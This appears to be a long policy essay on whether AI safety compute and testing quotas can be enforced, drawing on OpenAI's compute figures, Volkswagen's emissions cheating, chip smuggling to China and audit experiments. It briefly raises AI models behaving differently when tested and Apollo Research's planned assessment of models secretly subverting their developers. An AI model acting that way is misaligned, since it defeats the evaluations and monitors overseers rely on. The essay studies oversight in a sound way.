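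Some of OpenAI's own figures show where its compute went after a safety restriction. In the week after the company tightened security on 7 August, the number of graphics processing units (GPUs) allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number for other models rose by 17.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The increase offset about 85% of the decrease. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had previously used about a quarter of the GPUs in the analysis, and that the total fell by about 2%.

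The restriction therefore limited work on the model that worried OpenAI, and the compute moved elsewhere. The figures group GPUs by model, not by purpose, so the compute could have gone to safety research, products or making another model more capable. A regulator that wanted the freed compute to go to safety would have to require that separately and check that it happened.

Outsiders mostly agreed that the pause was sincere. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought it looked genuine but that its length and strength would depend on market pressure and how hard alignment is to verify, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The article also says that several senior alignment staff had recently left OpenAI. More compute may not help much if there are fewer experienced people to use it.

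### Counting the people who work on safety

In a 2026 article carried by Mint, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist reported that the leading AI companies declined to tell her how many people they employed on safety. She instead asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate the numbers from LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources. The firm identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees.

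The estimate could be too high or too low. Glass.ai included people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", participants in programmes that pay outsiders to find bugs, and temporary safety fellows. Some of these people may do little safety work. But Glass.ai would have missed employees who do not describe their work online.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the figures were too low. Anthropic said safety was part of all its key teams, so the estimate of 119 for the company left out many people whose daily work reduces risks from advanced AI. xAI did not reply. No company supplied its own figure, so Mint's readers could not tell how far off the estimate was.

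Glass.ai's total may have been too low. Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board, has put the company's safety staff at about 200, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a live blog about the two men's legal dispute. If Kolter and Glass.ai were counting the same kind of work, Anthropic's 119 and OpenAI's 200 would leave only 54 people for Google DeepMind and xAI together. DeepMind has about 4,000 employees and says it has an extensive safety team. Kolter probably used a broader definition. His 200 include people who write the specification for how models should behave or investigate misuse, whereas Kokotajlo's 16 worked only on risks from artificial general intelligence.

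Nobody outside the companies can settle whether they deliver the safety shares they promise, and compute shares are no easier to check than staff shares. To check compute, an auditor would need records of which job ran on which chips and a rule for deciding which jobs were safety work. To check staff, an auditor would need payroll data and some idea of how employees spend their time. An engineer who spends two days a week on monitoring software and three on a product could count as 0, 0.4 or 1 safety employees. The companies keep these records, write the job titles and choose what to announce. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that third parties cannot verify OpenAI's perplexity scores either.

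### Volkswagen passed every test

A legal duty to pass a test is harder to ignore than a promise, but Volkswagen got around one by cheating on the test. American law limited the nitrogen oxides that a new diesel car could emit. Volkswagen's cars met the limit whenever regulators tested them in a laboratory, but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount in ordinary driving. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars' software recognised an official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running, and turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. The company had installed the software in about 11 million cars worldwide, including about half a million in the United States.

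Volkswagen completed every test the law required, but the tests secured almost none of the clean air they were meant to, so the number of tests would have been a useless measure of compliance. Engineers could write software to recognise the laboratory procedure because it was public and hardly varied.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by putting measuring equipment in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen exceeded the limit by 15 to 35 times and another by 5 to 20 times, while a BMW generally met it. The researchers published these results in 2014, but the cheating had begun with cars of the 2009 model year, so it lasted for years despite compulsory tests and experienced regulators.

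Volkswagen's main American settlement, in 2016, was worth up to $14.7 billion, or about $30,000 for each of the roughly half a million cars. Much of that went to buying back cars and compensating their owners. Suppose cheating saved the company $500 a car. It would then have been profitable only if the chance of detection was below about 1.7%. Managers may have thought the chance was that low, or they may have expected a much smaller penalty, and a severe penalty doesn't deter people who don't foresee it.

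An AI model may likewise behave differently when it is being tested. Even if a rule required a hundred standard tests, the model could pass them all regardless of how it behaved with users.

### English hospitals and ambulances improved and cheated

Targets in the English health service had better results. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood (2006) studied a period when the government rated every hospital and ambulance service from zero to three stars, mainly on whether it met a few key targets. When ministers published the first ratings in 2001, 12 hospitals received no stars, and six of their chief executives lost their jobs.

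One target was for emergency departments to admit, transfer or discharge patients within four hours. The share of patients who stayed longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by 2004. Ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. That target had existed since 1996 but had little effect until it began to count towards the star ratings. Some services had been reaching only about 40% of these calls in time, but soon even the worst was reaching nearly 70%.

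The change in the ambulance services is unusually informative because the target stayed the same while the consequences of missing it became more serious. Managers could at first miss the target without much harm to themselves, as with a voluntary pledge. The contrast suggests that OpenAI's record with a promise it could safely break is a poor guide to what a developer would do if its executives might lose their jobs.

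But managers also gamed the targets. Inspectors found evidence that about a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to below eight minutes. The proportion of emergency calls that services classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%, too wide a range for real differences between patients to explain. A service could improve its score by moving difficult calls out of the category, much as an AI developer could improve its safety share by changing what counts as safety. Some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring waiting times. Patients sometimes waited in ambulances outside an emergency department until staff were confident of treating them within four hours, because the clock started only when they came in.

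Gaming is unlikely to explain all of the improvement. If an ambulance service had falsified one response time in ten, a rise from 40% to 70% would still include 20 percentage points of faster responses, though reclassified calls might account for some of those. Bevan and Hood conclude that reported performance improved substantially, but that nobody could say how far gaming had offset the improvement, because the government had made little systematic effort to check the data.

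The gain for patients also depended on how well the target matched what they needed. Faster ambulances and shorter waits help patients even if managers deliver them only to keep their jobs. Volkswagen's emissions test had value only as a sign of what the cars emitted on the road. Most safety tests of AI models are like the emissions test, because passing one has no value if the model is dangerous in use. A minimum amount of compute for safety researchers is closer to the ambulance target, since researchers can use the compute whatever the company's reasons for providing it. The English evidence is therefore more encouraging for compute minimums than for testing quotas. Under either policy, work that nobody measures would still tend to get less effort, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model.

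### Time and access for people who test AI

The EU requires model evaluations but does not specify testers' hours or access, so most arrangements with outside testers remain voluntary. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work within the company with the same access as employees, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. The assessors can use some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. These can include unfinished versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. An assessor who notices something odd may have to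 show that it falls within the evaluation before looking into it, which an employee could do straight away.

OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise. As in 2024, OpenAI might be able to say it kept a commitment by referring to a narrower one.

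Apollo's assessment shows how much work such an arrangement can involve. Six of its people will spend four months within OpenAI, or 24 person-months in all. They will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, which Apollo calls subversion. They divide the question into four claims:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Demanding tests do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
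- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

That allows about six person-months for each claim, which is far more than a few days with a finished model. The claim about internal use is still hard to check in that time, because six people cannot read everything OpenAI's models have done within the company. The assessors will presumably rely on its monitoring systems and the behaviour those systems have flagged, so they might miss anything the systems missed.

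Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect what readers can judge. It cannot publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These terms limit what the public will learn, but make it difficult for OpenAI to hide that something is missing. The pilot had only just begun when Mowshowitz wrote, so nobody yet knew how often OpenAI would use these powers.

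There may also be too few good evaluators to repeat such work for every model. If all four organisations assigned as many people as Apollo, one full assessment would take 96 person-months. Assessing three major models a year from each of five developers would take 1,440 person-months, or 120 full-time specialists. That is about a third of the safety staff that Glass.ai found at the four leading companies. A government that required this by law in 2027 would probably get shorter assessments, less experienced assessors, or both.

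METR is already in heavy demand. Besides its work on Anthropic's data, it helped investigate the Hugging Face incident and is now one of OpenAI's four assessors. The notes to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast discussion about slowing AI development, refer to METR's "monopoly on trust". They also mention $10 million for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, apparently its budget. The Institute for Progress recommends $84 million a year, more than eight times as much. At an illustrative $400,000 per evaluator, including equipment, $10 million would pay for 25 people.

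### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Supporters and critics of floors could settle much of their disagreement by comparing what developers report with what they deliver, before and after a floor becomes law. Several developers could let the same independent auditors examine their staffing and their records of which jobs ran on which chips, from a year before the law took effect until two years after. The auditors would decide which jobs were safety research without seeing the company's labels, and would count the serious faults that testers found before each model's release and those discovered only afterwards. If the audited share rose to about the legal minimum and fewer serious faults were discovered after release, the floor would be working. If the reported share rose but the audited share did not, the critics would be right about false reporting. If both shares rose but just as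 many serious faults were discovered after release, developers would be doing the required work without making their models noticeably safer.

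## Can regulators detect hidden compute and false reports?

A quota deters a developer only if the regulator is likely enough to discover and prove a breach. That probability is p in the condition S > pF. Supporters of compute limits expect p to be high, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips that only a few companies can make. Critics expect developers to hide chips or misreport how they used them. No government has rationed compute among its own developers, so the nearest real test is the American attempt to keep advanced AI chips away from Chinese companies.

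### Country limits that nobody enforced

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), added quotas for most of the world. Mobile World Live reported that 18 trusted countries could buy without limit. Most others could import up to 50,000 GPUs each, or 100,000 if their governments reached an agreement with Washington. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), BIS would normally have approved licences until a country reached its cap.

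The rule would have made companies in a capped country share one allowance, which could have tested the prediction that buyers exaggerate their needs when an input is rationed. But BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), and formally withdrew it in November 2026. The evidence therefore comes from the restrictions on China, which limited the country to almost none of the best chips. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials have reviewed some license applications case by case since January 2026, instead of presuming that they should refuse them.

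### How many chips reached China

Chips differ in speed, so analysts measure smuggling in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's total compute and 13 times the cap that an ordinary country would have faced under the January 2025 rule.

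Nearly 300,000 of those units appear in indictments and investigative reporting, and the rest of the estimate allows for undetected smuggling. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* points out that the total also depends on how much of the allegedly diverted equipment arrived, which is presumably why the low end of Epoch AI's range is slightly below the documented amount.

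Other methods give very different amounts. Juniewicz compared customs records in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling, though the two countries may also have classified or valued the same goods differently. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the consultancy SemiAnalysis, measures the chips by electrical power and reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At an illustrative 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling, that would be about 1.07 million H100s, which is within Epoch AI's range.

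Researchers who trace individual transactions find far less. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million, and 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. At that price, the 660,000 H100s in Epoch AI's central estimate would cost about $20 billion, and the transactions C4ADS traced come to less than 0.1 per cent of that.

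These figures give only a rough idea of p. If the allegations are true, about 45% of the smuggled compute was publicly known under the central estimate, or less than a fifth if the true total was 1.6 million units. But p includes only breaches that a regulator can prove, and many of these allegations have not reached a court.

Detection was also slow. In October 2026 American prosecutors announced the arrest of a computer company's owner for allegedly helping to send servers worth more than $300 million to China in 2023 and 2024. A prosecution two years later may deter other smugglers, but a developer could train and release several models in that time. A compute limit can stop a dangerous training run only if inspectors can find the chips within weeks.

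### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries without importing them. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centres in Southeast Asia therefore bought the chips and rented them to Chinese customers, apparently without breaking the rules.

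ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provided about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026, and about a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models. That third is equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. ChinaTalk calls these numbers illustrative. In April, before it changed its estimation model, it had put the overall share at more than a third. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute.

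Most of the rented capacity that analysts can track is easy to find. About 94% of the overseas compute at sites with apparent Chinese tenants is in three data centres in Johor, Malaysia. The estimates are uncertain because outsiders can see a building but may not know who uses the machines in it.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

On 16 November BIS released a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around the chip restrictions by renting computing power, and it took effect three days later. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that will provide a large amount of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

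BIS sets the limit at 12 million units of *total processing performance* (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here’s what you need to know* cites a TPP of 15,832 for the H100, so the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s.

In 16-bit arithmetic, that is 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s. At its full rated speed, a cluster of this size would take about five months to perform 10^25 FLOP and more than four years to perform 10^26. The limit is far below what a developer needs to train a leading model quickly. It is a licensing threshold, not a ban, although it would work as a ceiling if BIS refused every application.

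BIS adds together the capacity of linked data centres that share work, which partly answers Dean Ball's objection that a developer could split a training run among several sites. The rule still applies after delivery, so a data centre that already owns the chips needs permission before it provides more than the limit to Chinese customers. BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers. If the data centre won't say, the supplier must resolve the matter before shipping. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

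The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter reports the shipments monthly. These reports give BIS a regular record of how many chips each buyer received, but not of how the buyer used them.

That omission matters because BIS exempts computing used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses the next video to show. The operator of the two largest Johor sites earns 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. To apply the exemption properly, BIS must know whether that company's chips are ranking videos or training a language model. ChinaTalk also says the rule does not currently cover data centres in the United States.

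How BIS enforces the rule could matter more than where it set the limit. In ChinaTalk's model, each additional 10% of China's rented compute that BIS stops delays the growth of the country's frontier compute by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. Stopping 80% instead of 30% would therefore add at least five months to the delay.

BIS now maintains that its rules had prohibited the earlier rentals since 2023, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). But a court might hesitate to punish a company for something BIS had appeared to allow. The breach would then be hard to prove even though it was easy to detect, so p would be low.

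### What investigators have established about Nvidia

The main diversion inquiry concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers and has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) and Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, support the following account of where the main questions stood:

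| Question | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Have smugglers taken Nvidia chips into China? | Huang accepts that they have |
| Did Megaspeed smuggle chips? | Unproven: Nvidia says it has found no proof but is still investigating, as is the Justice Department |
| Did Nvidia knowingly sell to smugglers? | Unproven: Huang denies it |
| Did Huang give confidential information to a Megaspeed executive with whom he had an affair? | Unproven: Huang denies it, and a committee of Nvidia's board is investigating |

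Lawmakers who questioned Nvidia's general counsel privately said that he had contradicted Huang and that the company's controls were inadequate, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). No court has ruled on the lawmakers' assessments.

Huang also testified that Nvidia had tried to inspect its shipments to Megaspeed, but Megaspeed blocked some inspections. Nvidia then stopped selling to it. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Is Back at Nvidia. Major Investigations Still Surround Him* dates the internal ban to around June 2025. Megaspeed had presumably bought most of its chips by then. A manufacturer can provide useful information about its customers, but it earns money from each sale and may not check them closely before it has been paid.

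The case also raises doubts about how firmly a government would punish a company it considers important. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, less than two weeks after he resigned and before its own investigation finished. President Trump had pressed for his return, and Nvidia's shares closed 31.5% higher that day, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia board’s Jensen Huang reversal raises doubts about independence, critics say*. ChinaTalk thinks it is now uncertain whether the Commerce Department will enforce the November rule. Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that the Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary if he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

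### Why a domestic quota is a different problem

A regulator would find it easier to investigate a developer in its own country. Export officials are looking for chips in places they often have no right to enter, and the local government may want the chips to stay there. They can prosecute an intermediary in the United States, but the Chinese company that received the chips may never appear in court. An American developer has offices, bank accounts and senior staff within reach of American courts. A regulator with the right powers could demand its contracts, question its engineers under oath and inspect its data centres.

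But finding a domestic developer's chips would prove less than finding smuggled ones. An unlicensed restricted chip in Shanghai is itself evidence of a breach, whereas a domestic developer would usually own its chips legally and break the quota only by how it used them. It might understate the size of a training run or record product development as safety research. The smuggling estimates therefore probably understate how well a regulator could find a domestic developer's hardware, but they are little help in estimating its chance of catching a false report about how that hardware was used.

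A developer could also send jobs to a data centre abroad. The November rule offers a model for dealing with this, because it depends on where the customer is headquartered as well as where the chips are. The regulator would still need the foreign data centre to cooperate.

### What the available records can show

Cloud companies' billing records are probably the easiest place to start. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that cloud providers could keep records for governments and help verify what large customers report. Providers already know how many chips each customer rents, which type, and for how long. A regulator can use this to calculate the most computing the customer could have done on those chips.

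Suppose a developer rents 40,000 H100s for 60 days. At full rated speed, the chips could perform about 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP. If they ran at 40% of that speed, they performed 8.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below a ceiling of 10^26. At 55%, they performed 1.13 × 10^26, which is above it. The rental bill is the same in both cases. It could prove that the developer stayed below 10^27, but a regulator enforcing the lower ceiling would also need data on what fraction of their rated speed the chips reached.

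Cloud providers may be able to distinguish training from inference by measuring traffic between chips, without reading the customer's data. Each provider can't see what the customer rents elsewhere, so a regulator would have to combine several companies' records. The method is also weaker for a developer that owns its data centres, because the records then come from the company under investigation.

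A *chip registry* would list the owner of every advanced chip and record each sale. It could reveal that a developer had bought 100,000 chips and declared only 80,000. It would be less complete for chips sold before it began, including any already smuggled.

Some registries would add *location checks*. A chip sends a signed reply to a message from a trusted server, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within 4 milliseconds of sending its message, the chip can be no more than 600 kilometres away, because even at the speed of light in a vacuum a signal could not travel farther and back in that time. That rules out Beijing. The check would help against smuggling, but it would not reveal that a Chinese company was renting a chip in Johor.

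Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had developed and deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, but said no company could stop smuggling alone. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require location checks on exported chips. The bill had bipartisan support in December 2026 but was not yet law.

Power use is a good way to find a large data centre. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 100,000 H100s need 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use. The 758 chips allowed by the November rule need only about 1 megawatt and would be much easier to overlook. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose both their GPU imports and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An inspector could then compare the two. A data centre that declared 10,000 H100s but drew 40 megawatts would have to explain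 why it was using almost three times the power those chips need.

Training logs could show what the chips did. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that developers keep a record of each training run and that chips occasionally save a copy of the model's weights. An inspector could repeat randomly chosen parts of the run and check that they produced the saved weights. If a fraction f of the parts are false and the inspector repeats n of them, the chance of finding at least one is

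1 − (1 − f)^n.

An inspector who repeats 60 randomly chosen parts of a training run and checks them against the developer's record has a 95% chance of catching a developer that falsified 5% of the record, but only a 45% chance if it falsified 1%. If the record has 10,000 parts of equal length, repeating 60 takes 0.6% of the original compute. The calculation assumes that a false part always fails the check, but it may not, because large training runs do not repeat exactly. The logs also don't cover chips that the developer never declared.

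Employees may know about undeclared chips or a project's real purpose. People who had worked with OpenAI's Superalignment team revealed that it received far less than the promised 20% of compute, which no chip registry would have shown. If each person who knows about a false report has a 3% chance of disclosing it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so that year is 14% with five people and 70% with 40. A company could make disclosure less likely by telling fewer people, but a large training run takes many engineers. Witnesses may also be mistaken or have a grievance, so a regulator would want documents as well.

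These methods are at different stages of development. Bills and electricity meters exist, and Nvidia has begun to deploy its anti-smuggling software. More ambitious systems are mostly proposals. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six approaches that governments could combine, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes. Baker and colleagues warn that many of the technologies have yet to be built or thoroughly tested.

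Even a perfect count of chips would not show whether a developer had met a minimum for safety work. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, all registered, in the right place and using the expected amount of power. Its registration, location and power records would be the same whether it gave 5% or 20% of its compute to safety research. To tell the difference, an auditor would have to examine a sample of jobs, read the code and ask researchers what each experiment was for. The result would depend on the auditor's judgement, so it matters who chooses and pays the auditor.

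### The Gujarat audit experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when firms no longer choose their auditors. The experiment, run with the state's environmental regulator, covered 473 industrial plants. Gujarat required such plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, so an auditor who reported a violation could lose the client.

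The researchers randomly selected about half of the plants for a different system. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated the auditors' measurements at some plants, in what the study calls back-checks. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particulates, a form of air pollution, but the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, much as Soviet managers' false claims were often just above the plan's targets.

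Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and plants reduced their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. Better reports alone would not have made the air cleaner, so plants evidently cut their emissions when they expected the regulator to receive accurate figures.

The particulate figures give a rough value for p. If all the violations that auditors reported were real, the old system caught 7 out of every 59 violators, or about 12%. If the new system had removed 80% of the false passes for particulates, it would have caught about 49 of the 59, or 82%. A regulator that caught 12% would need a penalty more than eight times the saving to deter a violation, but one that caught 82% would need only about 1.2 times the saving. (The 80% covers several pollutants, so the second figure is only an illustration.)

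The reforms were introduced together, so the experiment does not show how much random assignment would achieve without central payment or back-checks. The experiment would also be harder to repeat with AI companies, because two competent auditors might disagree about whether an AI experiment counts as safety research, whereas engineers can measure the smoke from a chimney again. A government could still have a second team classify some of the same jobs without seeing the first team's answers. Finding enough auditors might be more difficult, and random assignment achieves little if only two organisations are qualified.

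### Who chooses the embedded evaluators

Under Illinois's audit law, as in the old Gujarat system, the audited company hires the auditor. The law's ban on financial interests and on fees that depend on the findings should help, but an auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to avoid offending the developer.

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 could make false reports easier to detect, because an evaluator with an employee's access could see internal records that no outsider receives. So far METR has examined some of Anthropic's internal data, and OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo Research and three other organisations somewhat narrower access.

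In these arrangements the developer agrees to admit a particular evaluator, whereas in Gujarat the researchers assigned one. The evaluators have some protection, such as Apollo's right to explain how OpenAI's deletions affect its reports, and they would damage their reputations by approving false claims. METR has said in the past that it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations. But a developer that disliked a report could decline to renew the arrangement, and a company that never volunteered would have no evaluators.

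None of the four claims that Apollo will assess concerns how much compute OpenAI gives to safety research, which a regulator would need to know to enforce a quota. A regulator could add that question to a similar arrangement, as long as the evaluators could see the job records for the whole company.

### Measuring the chance of detection

A controlled trial could measure p directly. Several developers would agree to submit some false reports, and a small independent group would know what was false. Some reports would leave out training jobs that used 1% to 20% of a company's compute. Others would label product work as safety research. Inspectors would know about the trial but not which reports were false. They would have the records and powers that a proposed law would give them. The organisers would assign half of the inspection teams at random and let the developers choose the others.

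The trial would measure how many false reports each team found, how long it took, and how often it accused a developer that had reported honestly. If the randomly assigned teams found nine out of ten large omissions within a month, with few false accusations, regulators could enforce a ceiling on declared data centres. If the teams found the missing jobs but not the mislabelled ones, regulators could enforce a ceiling but not a minimum share for safety research. If the teams missed half of the large omissions even with full access, the critics would be right that regulators could enforce neither rule.

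## Quota designs that reduce the gain from evasion

A regulator that cannot raise p, the chance of proving a breach, may still be able to reduce S, the gain from it. That gain depends partly on where a quota begins, how often a developer has to settle its account, and whether good results lead to a harder target. Changing these details stops some kinds of gaming but usually makes another kind possible. No government has tried such designs on AI developers, so claims about how developers would respond are inferences from theory or from other industries.

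### Abrupt and gradual cut-offs

In France, a firm with 50 employees must set up a works council, a body that represents the staff, with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll. It must also share profits with its employees and take on several other duties that a firm with 49 does not have. Many more French firms report 49 employees than 50. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses the firms' tax returns to estimate that the duties cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. It estimates the loss to the French economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could have fallen freely.

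The cluster at 49 came from evasion rather than avoidance. Firms had grown past the 50-employee threshold and reported that they had not, instead of legally staying small. The cluster disappeared when Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, counted employees from payroll records instead. The share of firms that under-reported rose from about 50% to about 70% at the threshold, and firms just above it were especially likely to leave out exactly enough employees to report 49.

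These firms risked very little by declaring a false number of employees. The number did not affect their tax bills, so tax inspectors gave it little attention, and labour inspectors used a different definition of size. But unions and employees could look it up online. About 25% of firms that declared just under 50 employees had a works council the following year, compared with 60% of those that declared just over 50. When firms were grouped by actual size, there was practically no jump at 50. Payroll records were more accurate because software produced them automatically and errors could bring heavy fines.

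This evidence weakens the idea that French firms stop growing at 49 employees, and Askenazy and colleagues found that the under-reporters grew about as fast as other firms. It weakens the 2.3% estimate less, because that estimate depends mainly on a shortage of firms of all sizes above the threshold. Garicano and colleagues had seen that the cluster was weaker in payroll data and got similar results using that data. Still, their calculation assumes that firms with more than 50 employees obey the rules, and many did not. France Stratégie (2025), a research body attached to the French government, finds only a slight excess of firms below the threshold.

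An AI developer that reports its own compute would be in a similar position to these firms. Suppose a law requires any developer that uses more than 100 million chip-hours a year to give 20% of all its compute to safety work. A developer that used 101 million would owe 20.2 million, worth about $81 million at $4 each, and could escape the whole duty by hiding one million. A gradual rule could instead require 22.6% of whatever a developer used above 100 million. At that rate the developer with 100,000 accelerators, which uses 876 million chip-hours a year, would owe the same under both rules:

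| Chip-hours used | Owed under the abrupt rule | Owed under the gradual rule | Saved by hiding one million (abrupt) | Saved by hiding one million (gradual) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 million | 20.2 million | 0.2 million | $81 million | $0.9 million |
| 200 million | 40 million | 22.6 million | $0.8 million | $0.9 million |
| 876 million | 175 million | 175 million | $0.8 million | $0.9 million |

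The gradual rule removes the large reward for slightly underreporting compute near the threshold. But it also requires much less of medium-sized developers and slightly increases what large developers gain from each chip-hour they hide.

A ceiling on compute is harder to make gradual. A government could let developers exceed it if they waited longer and tested more, but then the rule would no longer forbid anything. If the limit has to be sharp, the regulator should check developers just below it most carefully. It could not rely on developers clustering there to reveal cheating, as researchers did with firms in France, because five or ten developers are too few to form a cluster.

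### Averaging and banking

Firms in France used to take on the duties once they had exceeded 50 employees for 12 months out of the previous three years. Under a 2019 law known as PACTE, a firm crosses a threshold only after reaching it for five consecutive years, according to Soulier Avocats' *What are the labor implications of the so-called PACTE Law*. A firm that briefly takes on extra staff therefore has less reason to hide them.

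However, a single year below the threshold ends the duty at once, as Flichy Grangé's *The loi Pacte and its effect on company staff thresholds* explained when the law was still a bill. A firm could employ 60 people for four years and 49 in the fifth, then repeat the cycle without ever taking on the duty. Its five-year average would be almost 58, so a rule based on that average would cover it.

Averaging would also suit safety work, which comes in bursts. A developer might need 30% of its compute for safety in the quarter before a release and 12% in the quarter after. A quota of 20% every quarter would give it a reason to report some of the pre-release work late, much as Soviet factories moved output between months. An annual average removes that reason, but it also lets the developer postpone all its safety work until the end of the year, after it has released its model. OpenAI's promise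 of 20% over four years also left room for this kind of delay.

A quarterly minimum limits how much safety work a developer can postpone. Suppose a developer with 876 million chip-hours a year must use 20% of its compute for safety work over the year and at least 15% in each quarter. It can postpone at most 33 million chip-hours of that work to the last quarter, when it would have to use 35% of its compute for safety. Without the quarterly minimum, it could postpone 131 million, which is all the safety work it would have done in the first three quarters at a steady 20%.

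Banking goes further by letting a developer carry credit for extra work over to a later year. A developer that finds something alarming in March could double its safety work and be required to do less afterwards. The regulator should record credits in operations instead of percentages, because a percentage point represents more work as a developer's fleet grows. If a developer exceeds its quota by five percentage points this year, it has done 44 million chip-hours of extra work. If its fleet then doubles and it uses the five points next year, it avoids 88 million. Credits should also expire, because a developer could otherwise build them up with routine work in a quiet year and use them when a dangerous model most needed attention.

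Banking is a worse idea for compute ceilings than for testing quotas, because a developer could save several years of unused compute for one exceptionally large run. Permits that developers can save create the same risk.

### Changing a quota without punishing good performance

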